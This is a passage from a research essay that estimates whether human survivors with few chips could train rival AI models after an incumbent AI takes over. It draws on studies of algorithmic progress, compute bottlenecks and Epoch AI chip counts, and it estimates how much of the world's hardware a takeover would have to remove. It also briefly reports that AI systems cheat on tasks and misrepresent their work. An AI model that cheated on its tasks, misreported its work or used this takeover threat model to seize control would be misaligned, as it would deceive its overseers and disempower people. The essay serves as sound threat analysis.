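The cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen more than the compute needed. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026), Karpathy attributes the drop in cost to better chips, software, algorithms and data. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) separates these causes for his earlier retraining of GPT-2, which cost $672 in 2024. The price of a FLOP had fallen about tenfold since 2019, and he needed about a third as many FLOP. The remaining factor of a little over two is probably because he kept his chips busier. These estimates are approximate because OpenAI never said exactly how it trained GPT-2.

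If cheaper chips also account for a factor of ten in the 600-fold fall, the remaining factor of 60 comes from other improvements, which is a factor of about 1.8 a year. Survivors without a chip industry would benefit only from those other improvements.

The same post finds an *r* of about 1.6 from 2019 to 2026 in a stricter contest, where contestants must use the same text and a model of fixed size. None of the winning changes clearly saves more in larger models, and some probably work only at the size used in the contest.

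### Savings that grow with scale

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, came out almost six years apart. If *r* is 10, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, but Ho points out that the two designs look fairly similar.

Ho and colleagues' rate amounts to a 22,000-fold reduction in the training compute needed for a given ability between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments to see which inventions could account for it.

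They started with ablations, experiments in which researchers replace one part of a system and see how much worse it gets. Their system was a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million weights. They compared modern parts with older ones by how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss:

- A newer activation function, the simple formula that each unit applies to its input, saved a factor of 1.17.
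- A newer way of telling the model where each word stands saved 1.44.
- A newer optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights, saved 1.67.
- Rescaling the numbers inside the model at an earlier point saved 1.87.
- Different schedules for how fast the model learns changed the compute by less than 5%.

Multiplying the separate savings from four changes gives a factor of 3.55, but together the changes cut compute by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in the Model T. Replacing one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each invention contributed.

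They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of language model that Transformers replaced after 2017. At this small scale, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. Adding published estimates for the inventions they didn't test raised the total saving to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights, and found that the saving grew with scale. The Transformer's loss above the unavoidable minimum fell in proportion to *C*^(−0.093), where *C* is the compute, and the LSTM's in proportion to *C*^(−0.067). The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By these fits, ten times more compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. A Transformer with parts from 2017 improved with scale almost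 as fast as a modern one, so the savings from the small later inventions don't seem to grow with scale.

Another saving that depends on scale came from a better way to divide compute between the size of the model and the amount of training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into more weights. Two years later, researchers working on a model called Chinchilla showed that the number of weights and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. The more compute a developer has, the more it wastes by following the older rule. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this saving from the published formulas, assuming that developers had followed Kaplan's advice.

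Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, suggests that the change from LSTMs to Transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6, or about 3,360 in total. The savings from the first two depend on the amount of training compute. They make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and could also account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. The total makes *r* about 2.1 a year over the whole period. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be as little as 20-fold, which makes *r* about 1.3 a year.

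These numbers depend on a very long extrapolation. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100s, a chip from 2017, and Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves several factors of ten beyond them. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, even with the curves fixed at their 10¹⁶ FLOP values. Engineers have also spent years learning to scale up Transformers, while few have tried with LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. The finding that the advantage grows is more secure than any estimate of its size.

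The experiments also leave out better data and everything after 2023. Ho doubts that scale explains all recent progress, because models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is a more likely cause. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) suggests that scale could matter more than Gundlach and colleagues think. Gundlach and colleagues assign a fixed twofold compute saving to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Forethought cites two papers in which that saving grows with compute, to 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

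### Slower progress for a group with few chips

If savings depend on scale, *r* varies with the scale at which a group trains. Each improvement that lets a group match R1 with less compute also reduces the scale of its training, so the next such improvement saves less. A group therefore can't assume that a rate from the table will hold until the training fits on a few gaming cards.

Survivors would keep the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, but R1's 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP already reflects the savings from both. Gundlach and colleagues show how past rates can mislead by imagining developers who train the same kind of mixture-of-experts model every year with increasing compute. The developers invent nothing, yet the efficiency of their models rises by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, though not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. A group with a fixed stock of chips wouldn't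 get even the apparent gain, and would need new inventions that work at its own scale.

Forethought draws a similar conclusion about the draft treaty, which would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. If most of the past reductions in required compute came from larger training runs, the cap would remain effective for longer than the treaty's threefold rate implies. An incumbent AI's limits on people's chips would also remain effective for longer.

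Better data could be an exception. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text helps small models most, because these models have little capacity to waste, and Forethought cites a paper in which filtering stops being useful once there is enough compute. A group that had saved a well-filtered collection of text could therefore benefit. It might also find a new design that does unusually well on little compute, since, according to Gundlach and colleagues, progress comes mostly from rare, large changes.

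The high catch-up rates wouldn't apply to a rival AI, because it would need abilities that none of the survivors' stored models had. The survivors would have no stronger model to distil and no published method to copy. Scher's figure of 16 to 60 times a year is evidence of how quickly people might recreate something like R1 while the industry is still running, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly they could build something more capable.

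All of these rates were also measured while compute was growing rapidly. The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, and researchers had more and more chips for testing ideas. Nobody has measured *r* while the world's research compute was flat or shrinking, and *r* might be far lower then if new methods are hard to find without large experiments.

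## Whether AI research can advance without large experiments

Survivors with few chips would probably need new methods to build something better than their stored models. AI researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it, so searching for new methods also takes compute. The search takes much less if ideas that work in tiny models also work in big ones.

### What past discoveries cost

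*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations from published papers that were used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models from 2024, and estimates how much compute researchers used to develop each one. Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI, added up the FLOP for all the models trained for each paper, and recorded the speed of the researchers' chips where the paper gave enough detail.

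Some of his figures are below, with the time that one H100 would need at 40% of its rated speed.

| Innovation | Year | FLOP for the experiments | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 6 hours |
| The Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 28 hours |
| Rotary position embedding, a way to mark word order | 2021 | 10²⁰ | 3 days |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of a Transformer | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 18 days |
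| The Chinchilla correction | 2022 | 10²³ | 8 years |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 9 years |
| Multi-token prediction, training a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 30 years |

Barnett then worked out how many of the 36 innovations could have been developed under a limit on compute or hardware. About half used no more compute than GPT-2's training did, and about half used no more hardware than eight H100s. Most of the innovations that used more hardware than that are ways to spread a training run over many chips, which a group with only eight chips wouldn't need. Researchers can also do more computation on the same chips by running them for longer, and eight H100s would complete the Chinchilla experiments in about a year. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

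But his list includes only successes. It leaves out the failed experiments, the earlier research that each paper built on, and most of the later work that checked whether an idea held up in large models. If a hundred ideas fail for each one that works, a discovery that appears to take 28 hours on one H100 would actually take about four months. On the other hand, these researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to economise, so they may have used more than they needed, and nobody knows which error is larger.

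Discoveries are also becoming more expensive. Among innovations that took a significant amount of training, the compute used rose about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys rose only about 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 80 years on one H100. Researchers may have used up the ideas that need little compute, or they may run bigger experiments when they have more chips. Barnett's data fit both explanations. A group with few chips would have serious difficulty making discoveries if the first is right, but could get by with smaller experiments if the second is.

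### Gains in small models and large ones

The Transformer was a cheap discovery, yet Gundlach and colleagues found that most of its advantage appears at large scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted seven innovations by this kind of dependence. They call an innovation compute-independent if it saves a similar proportion of compute at every scale. A compute-dependent innovation saves little in small models, or even makes them worse, but saves a lot in large ones. They measured the saving as

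*C*ᵦ / *C*ₑ,

where *C*ᵦ is the compute that the older method needs to reach some level of performance, and *C*ₑ is what the newer method needs to reach the same level.

They estimated from published results that the Transformer cut the compute needed 20- to 50-fold and mixture-of-experts models cut it 7- to 11-fold. Sparse attention, in which a model relates each token to only some of the earlier ones, cut it 5- to 7-fold. They classed all three as compute-dependent, along with multi-query attention, which doesn't reduce training compute but lets the trained model generate text about 12 times as fast.

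The innovations classed as compute-independent save less compute than the compute-dependent ones. Rotary position embedding and layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a model, each cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.7. FlashAttention saves no FLOP, but it runs two to four times as fast because it moves data around the chip more efficiently.

Sanderson and colleagues then tested five of the seven in nanoGPT, Karpathy's simple reimplementation of GPT-2. They trained models with about 50 million and 110 million weights. They stopped each run after 50,000 steps, although fully training the standard nanoGPT model takes about 600,000. The table gives the compute saving for each change, and a value below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

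| Change | 50 million weights | 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention, layer normalisation and rotary embedding together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The compute-dependent changes improved with model size, as expected. But the combined saving from the compute-independent changes almost halved when the model roughly doubled in size, so calling them compute-independent seems too strong. Two model sizes and unfinished training runs are too little evidence to tell whether the saving would keep shrinking. The figure for the larger model with sparse attention also looks wrong. That model reached a lower loss than the unmodified one, so its figure should have been above 1.

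Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware restrictions would slow progress but not stop it. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained with less than a tenth of the chip-hours Meta used for a comparable Llama model. The training still took 2.8 million chip-hours, far more than a group with a few chips could manage.

Henry Josephson, who worked on the same experiments, puts more stress on the limits of small-scale research. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), he writes that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. The history of the Transformer supports his point about validating improvements more than his point about finding them. Sanderson and colleagues base their 20-fold estimate on a translation model that took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, which one H100 could do in little more than two hours. A small group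 could have noticed that advantage, and even seen it grow, as Gundlach and colleagues did with models of under 30 million weights. But it couldn't have checked that the growth continued in a model like R1, which took a million times as much compute as the translation model.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that Keller Jordan started in 2024, is a much wider search for training improvements at this scale. Contestants use eight H100s to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss, and within a year they had cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. Jordan developed the Muon optimiser while working on the contest. The Chinese company Moonshot AI later used a modified version to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights.

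The Muon optimizer shows that a discovery made on eight chips can carry over to a model thousands of times as large. But Moonshot had to change Muon to fix an instability that appeared only when the company scaled up training. Most speedrun improvements have not been shown to work in large models.

### Trading researchers against compute

If experiments are expensive, a group might make up for it by thinking harder about which ones to run. Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can replace another, and Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

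*Y* = [*aK*^*p* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*p*]^(1/*p*).

Here *Y* is the pace of progress, *K* is the compute available for research, *L* is research labour, and *a* is the weight given to compute. The exponent *p* determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *p*), which measures how easily labour and compute replace each other. They are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements, like cooks and ovens, if it is below 1. When they are complements, a shortage of either holds back progress.

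Suppose that *K*, *L* and *Y* all start at 1 and that *a* is 0.5. Now cut the compute a thousandfold and keep all the researchers. With an elasticity of 0.5, *p* is −1 and

*Y* = 1/(0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5) ≈ 0.002.

When the elasticity is 1, *p* is 0 and the formula becomes *K*^*a* × *L*^(1 − *a*), which here equals the square root of 0.001.

| Elasticity | Pace after a thousandfold cut in compute | Researchers needed to restore the old pace |
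|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | no number is enough |
| 1 | 3% | 1,000 times as many |
| 2 | 27% | about 4 times as many |

These results best fit case (b), a large society that has kept its engineers but gets no new chips. An isolated group, as in case (c), would also lose nearly all its researchers. If both inputs fall to a thousandth of their old levels, the formula predicts that the pace of research will too, whatever the elasticity. The actual loss might be a little smaller, since a few researchers are less likely to duplicate each other's work.

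### Two conflicting estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate the elasticity for AI research. They gathered staff numbers, wages, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. A company that wants the most research for its money should shift towards whichever input becomes relatively cheaper. The formula above then implies

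ln(*K*/*L*) = *σ* ln(*w*/*c*) + constant,

where *σ* is the elasticity, *w* is the wage and *c* is the price of compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2.

Whitfill and Wu first estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that compute and labour are strong substitutes. They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs. In this version, they replaced *K* with the number of such experiments, which is research compute divided by training compute, and estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

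The results conflict because they depend on whether compute is priced per FLOP or per near-frontier experiment. The price of a FLOP fell sharply relative to wages and companies bought far more compute per researcher, so compute seems to have replaced labour. But their training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as they would if their researchers couldn't do without those experiments.

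Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 drops to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements, when they calculate chip prices differently.

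If the elasticity is 2.58, a thousandfold cut in compute would slow the survivors' research to about a third of its old pace. In the near-frontier version, a group that trains models a thousand times smaller also needs experiments only a thousandth of the size, so it could run as many near-frontier experiments as a big laboratory. It could keep improving small models but couldn't test methods for a much larger one. It might therefore do well if a gaming card can run a human-level AI, as Byrnes thinks, and badly if a rival AI needs a data centre.

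### The argument about compute bottlenecks

Economists and AI researchers mostly use the formula to discuss the opposite situation, in which a company keeps its chips and gains millions of AI systems that do research. If those systems improved AI so quickly that progress kept accelerating without new hardware, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

In a passage that Davidson quotes, Epoch AI argues that if compute and labour are complements, adding researchers could speed up AI progress only until compute became the bottleneck. It knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between the two in AI research, so it used US manufacturing as an example, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. With that value, unlimited researchers could speed up progress only about 6-fold.

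Davidson considers this limit implausibly low. An unlimited number of brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop the hopeless ones early, run smaller ones and optimise every piece of software. He expects this to speed up progress more than tenfold. A washing-machine factory offers far fewer such opportunities. Economists have also typically measured these elasticities where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, so their estimates are weak evidence about changes of a thousandfold or more. Over longer periods they find elasticities closer to 1, perhaps because firms reorganise around whichever input they have most of.

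Davidson also argues that if a new method halves the compute that a model needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level of ability. In his view, useful experiments don't have to be near the size of the largest models. Training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips over the past decade, so the world could run fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. But if much of that progress came from the growth of training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, it doesn't show that small experiments were enough.

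A reader of the post's forum version, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, objected that the formula assumes compute and labour are in balance today. The reader argued that this would be an astonishing coincidence, because compute has grown so much faster than labour. Davidson replied that this was a good objection to the simple formula, but a weaker one when near-frontier experiments replace raw compute in it.

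He estimates that *p* is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which means an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10–40% chance that AI researchers could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in under a year without more hardware. "Effective" means that better methods count as if they were extra chips.

Davidson's range gives grounds for optimism about adding researchers, but much less for people who lose their chips. It implies that after a thousandfold cut in compute, the same number of researchers would work at 1–3% of their former pace, so a year's progress would take between 30 and 100 years. This estimate may be far off, because it relies on the kind of extreme extrapolation that Davidson criticises. He also thinks progress could come by whichever route needs the least compute, which the formula ignores.

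More recent work hasn't settled the question. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), argue that the data and assumptions on both sides are less reliable than most people realise, and call for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI systems as researchers but leaves bottlenecks in experimental compute to future research.

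### AI systems as researchers

A small group might try to use AI systems in place of the researchers it lacks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) reviews how far AI systems can already do AI research. Its authors include people at OpenAI and Anthropic, which provided some of the evidence.

Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026. By August, they were completing 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% earlier in the year. AI systems have also found better solutions to a problem in AI safety research than human experts did. An automated pipeline produced a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. But AI systems still cheat on tasks and misrepresent their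 work, and GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can finish in hours or days.

Much of this evidence comes from companies with enormous data centres, and it doesn't show how much of the work could have been done with a few chips. AI systems can write and debug code using only inference. They can also sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed, which could especially help a group with few chips, because each bad idea rejected saves an experiment. Such a group should also be able to find more efficient ways to do the same calculation, though the gains may be modest. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, discovered improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%.

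Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether the need for experiments would hold AI researchers back. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small models and might learn to do it better. The review also covers Ho and Whitfill's estimates of how much progress extra research labour produces. The central estimates for three fields of AI research are high enough for progress to accelerate once AI does all the research, but for two of the fields the uncertainty range includes values that are too low. The estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly, and Chan and colleagues note that the true values would be lower if compute were fixed or growing slowly.

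AI researchers also need chips to run on. Whitfill and Wu write total research labour as

*L* = *H* + *AK*ᵢ/*c*,

where *H* is human labour, *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K*ᵢ is the compute used to run AI researchers, and *c* is the compute that one of them takes at the starting level of quality. Cutting *K*ᵢ a thousandfold cuts their number a thousandfold too. So the example in which compute collapses and labour stays the same can't apply to a laboratory whose researchers are mostly AI systems.

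Chan and colleagues estimate how many such researchers a company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and AI systems have produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than current systems.

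Under the same assumptions, a model that uses a trillion weights for every token needs about 10¹⁸ FLOP to do a researcher's daily work. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for such a model at one byte per weight. If they reach a tenth of their rated speed, they could do the daily work of roughly 140 researchers, or anywhere from 14 to 1,400 given the same uncertainty about how many tokens that work takes. That would be a large research staff for an isolated settlement, if it had the weights of a model that could do the work.

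Running those 140 AI researchers would occupy all sixteen chips, however, leaving none for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiments, running AI researchers and training the final model as separate uses of compute, any of which can become a bottleneck. If the group used the chips for experiments for half of each day, it would have the work of about 70 AI researchers and as much compute for experiments as eight H100s running around the clock. It would have to split the chips' time rather than the chips themselves, because eight chips wouldn't have enough memory for the model.

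## How many AI chips exist and where they are

Survivors with sixteen H100s could run more than a hundred AI researchers if they had a model good enough for the work. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. Five American companies own most of that computing power, but the rest is still far more than sixteen H100s provide.

### Counting chips from company accounts

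Chip companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI works out most of the numbers from money. Three of its researchers, You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, explain how. Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. The researchers divide this revenue among chip models, mostly using what the company tells investors, and estimate an average price for each model from press reports and analysts' figures. Then

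chips sold = revenue from the model / average price.

Nvidia earned an estimated $126 billion from the H100 and its successor, the H200, up to October 2025, excluding versions made for China. Dividing that by a price of roughly $30,000 per chip gives 4.2 million chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company sold 4 million. For the next generation, called Blackwell, Epoch AI estimates 2.5 million chips and Huang's figure is 3 million. The method therefore seems accurate to within about 15% for Nvidia, but it may be less accurate for its competitors, which disclose less.

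Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. You et al. estimated the number of TPUs by dividing Google's estimated total payments to Broadcom by a modelled price per chip. For Amazon, they started from two large data centres with about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips and judged that these were around half of all Trainium2 chips in use. For Huawei, they relied on outside analysts, whose figures for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips.

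Epoch AI converts all these chips to H100-equivalents using each chip's specified number of 8-bit operations per second. One Google TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. For most of the resulting estimates, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom.

The total leaves out gaming cards, chips for self-driving cars, some weaker data-centre cards, chips from smaller makers and nearly everything sold before 2022. It also includes chips that have since failed or gone out of use, though Epoch thinks these make little difference because most of the stock is new. The omissions hardly affect a comparison between Google and Microsoft, but they matter more to people salvaging hardware, who could use any old card that still worked.

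### The total and how fast it grows

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025, about three times the total a year earlier. Not all of these chips were running, because owners need weeks or months to install them. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Other published totals are somewhat lower, such as the 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), probably because they stop at an earlier date.

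The computing power of all AI chips sold rose 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article about Epoch's newer figures. The total in mid-2025 was about 12 million H100-equivalents, so it must have been about 31 million in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs worth another 2 million in the third quarter of 2026.

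If 20 million H100s all worked on one training run at 40% of their rated speed, they would complete the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1 in a little over eight minutes. The world's chips therefore have far more computing power than a model like R1 needs, and an incumbent AI would have to remove nearly all of them to prevent anyone from training such a model.

An AI that took over later would also have more chips to remove. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) cites an Epoch forecast that the number of AI chips will double about every nine months and reach 200 million by the end of 2028. A thousandth of that would be 200,000 chips, ten times as many as a thousandth of the stock at the end of 2025.

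H100-equivalents understate how useful the newest chips are for running models. Epoch also estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when a model works through long tasks, which depends on the chip's memory and connections as well as its arithmetic speed. By that measure, world capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and one of Nvidia's GB300 chips does the work of eight H200s. Epoch calculated these figures, and in a test with the open-weight model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the calculated value.

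### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world's total, mostly in its own TPUs. Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

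| Owner | Share | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 25% | 5 million |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | about 46% | 9 million |
| Chinese companies, legal purchases | just over 5% | 1 million |
| Everyone else | about 24% | 5 million |

"Everyone else" includes Elon Musk's xAI, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, businesses that run their own models, and national laboratories. Epoch AI also mentions projects backed by governments outside the United States. These made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though companies seem to own most of the projects.

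The companies that build the most capable models mostly rent their chips or share them with a parent company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. Together they used about 6 million, which was probably less than half of the AI computing power running worldwide, so seizing their chips would have left most of it in place.

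### Where they are

It's harder to find out where the chips are than who owns them, since American companies also build data centres abroad. Stanford HAI counts more AI data centres in the United States than in any other country. One that Huawei built in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If Huawei's is typical, China's AI data centres are much smaller than American ones.

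Epoch AI maps individual sites using satellite images, building permits and company announcements. In March 2026 its map covered 5.2 million H100-equivalents, or 26% of the world's total according to its analysis *Largest AI Data Center*. By September the map covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the total. An attacker could therefore destroy or seize nearly half of the world's AI computing power by targeting 86 known sites. Much of the remaining 56%, which Epoch hadn't mapped, may also be in large data centres.

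Many countries have smaller clusters. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 1,456 H100s in the French supercomputer Jean Zay, 1,328 being installed in Italy, 8,192 at the Indian cloud company Yotta and 320 at Singapore's national supercomputing centre. The Italian chips come in 166 servers of eight, so two servers would be enough for the group with sixteen H100s.

If an incumbent AI had found and removed 99.9% of the stock at the end of 2025, the remaining 0.1% of 20 million would have been 20,000 H100-equivalents, or 1,250 sets of sixteen. The same share of the mid-2026 stock would have been more than 1,900 sets. So many sets would remain because a small group needs less than a millionth of the world's chips. To leave fewer than ten sets in human hands, the AI would have had to remove more than 99.999% of the mid-2026 stock.

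But the 20,000 leftover H100s could also be concentrated in two or three sites the size of Yotta's instead of spread among 1,250 groups, and an incumbent AI could deal with those sites within hours. Nvidia also sells most of its newer Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so there are fewer separate machines to lose track of than the number of chips suggests. A search would probably miss servers in universities, offices and warehouses more often than racks in data centres, but no public estimate shows how much of the stock is in such places.

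### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is some evidence of how easily people lose track of AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

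Epoch reached this estimate in two ways. It first added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of that total. In one, prosecutors allege that employees of the American server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres seem to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. In one of the much smaller cases, described by Fortune (2026), prosecutors say that two men used a fake property company in Tampa to send 400 older A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia.

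Courts haven't yet tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch reduced the total for both reasons, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion. The adjusted total was 530,000.

The other method estimates sales in China's grey market by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch used a range of 38 to 150 sellers and about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller. After adding chips that buyers import without a dealer, it estimated a total of 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch then combined the results of the two methods, giving more weight to the one based on known cases.

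Other estimates are similar, but they aren't independent. Epoch took much of its market model from researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, also built on their work. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called these data "patchy and likely unreliable". Its own estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000.

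If Epoch's median is right, people smuggled the equivalent of more than 41,000 sets of sixteen H100s past a government that was trying to stop them. That makes it plausible that a government would miss 0.1% of the world's chips, but it is weaker evidence that an incumbent AI would. Most smuggled chips presumably end up in Chinese data centres, where American officials can't go in to count them, but where they are connected to the grid and the internet. An AI that controlled those networks could find many of the chips from the records of the people using them.

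### Gaming cards and home computers

Epoch's total leaves out the hardware that is most widely scattered. Manufacturers ship tens of millions of graphics cards for personal computers each year. As a rough guess, suppose that 100 million are still working and that the average one is a quarter as fast as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which makes it about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Together they perform

10⁸ × 2 × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s,

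which is as much as 2 million H100s. Both inputs could be wrong by a factor of two or three, but gaming cards probably add something like a tenth to the stock of AI chips at the end of 2025.

Gaming cards would add much less to what people could train. A training program has to store its recent adjustments as well as the weights, and a common set-up takes about 16 bytes per weight. An RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes can therefore hold a model of at most 1.5 billion weights during training, about the size of the largest GPT-2. Many gaming cards have half that memory or less. To train anything larger, people have to split the model among several cards or keep moving parts of it in and out of slower memory. Cards that share the work must also exchange large amounts of data, and a home internet connection is thousands of times slower than the links inside an H100 server. Methods for pooling distant chips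 make up for only part of this slowdown.

Apple's Mac Studio and a few small desktop computers built on AMD or Nvidia chips have a single memory, shared by the processor and the graphics chip, that can hold 128 gigabytes or more. Ten computers with 128 gigabytes each have as much memory as sixteen H100s. In 2018 Apple stopped reporting how many Macs it sells, and sales figures wouldn't show how much memory the buyers chose, so any count is a guess. If 100,000 such machines exist, they make up 10,000 sets of ten, eight times the number of sets in the leftover 0.1% of AI chips. They read their memory several times more slowly than an H100 and do far less arithmetic. A group could use them to run a large stored model slowly, but they would help little in training one.

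### What each case leaves in human hands

In case (a), where society is intact and the incumbent AI watches it, society would keep the whole stock of chips and continue adding to it. A conspiracy that diverted 0.1% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 could match the compute used to train R1 in about six days. Epoch's estimates are far too rough to reveal a loss of that size, but the owners' records might, and the incumbent AI could read them.

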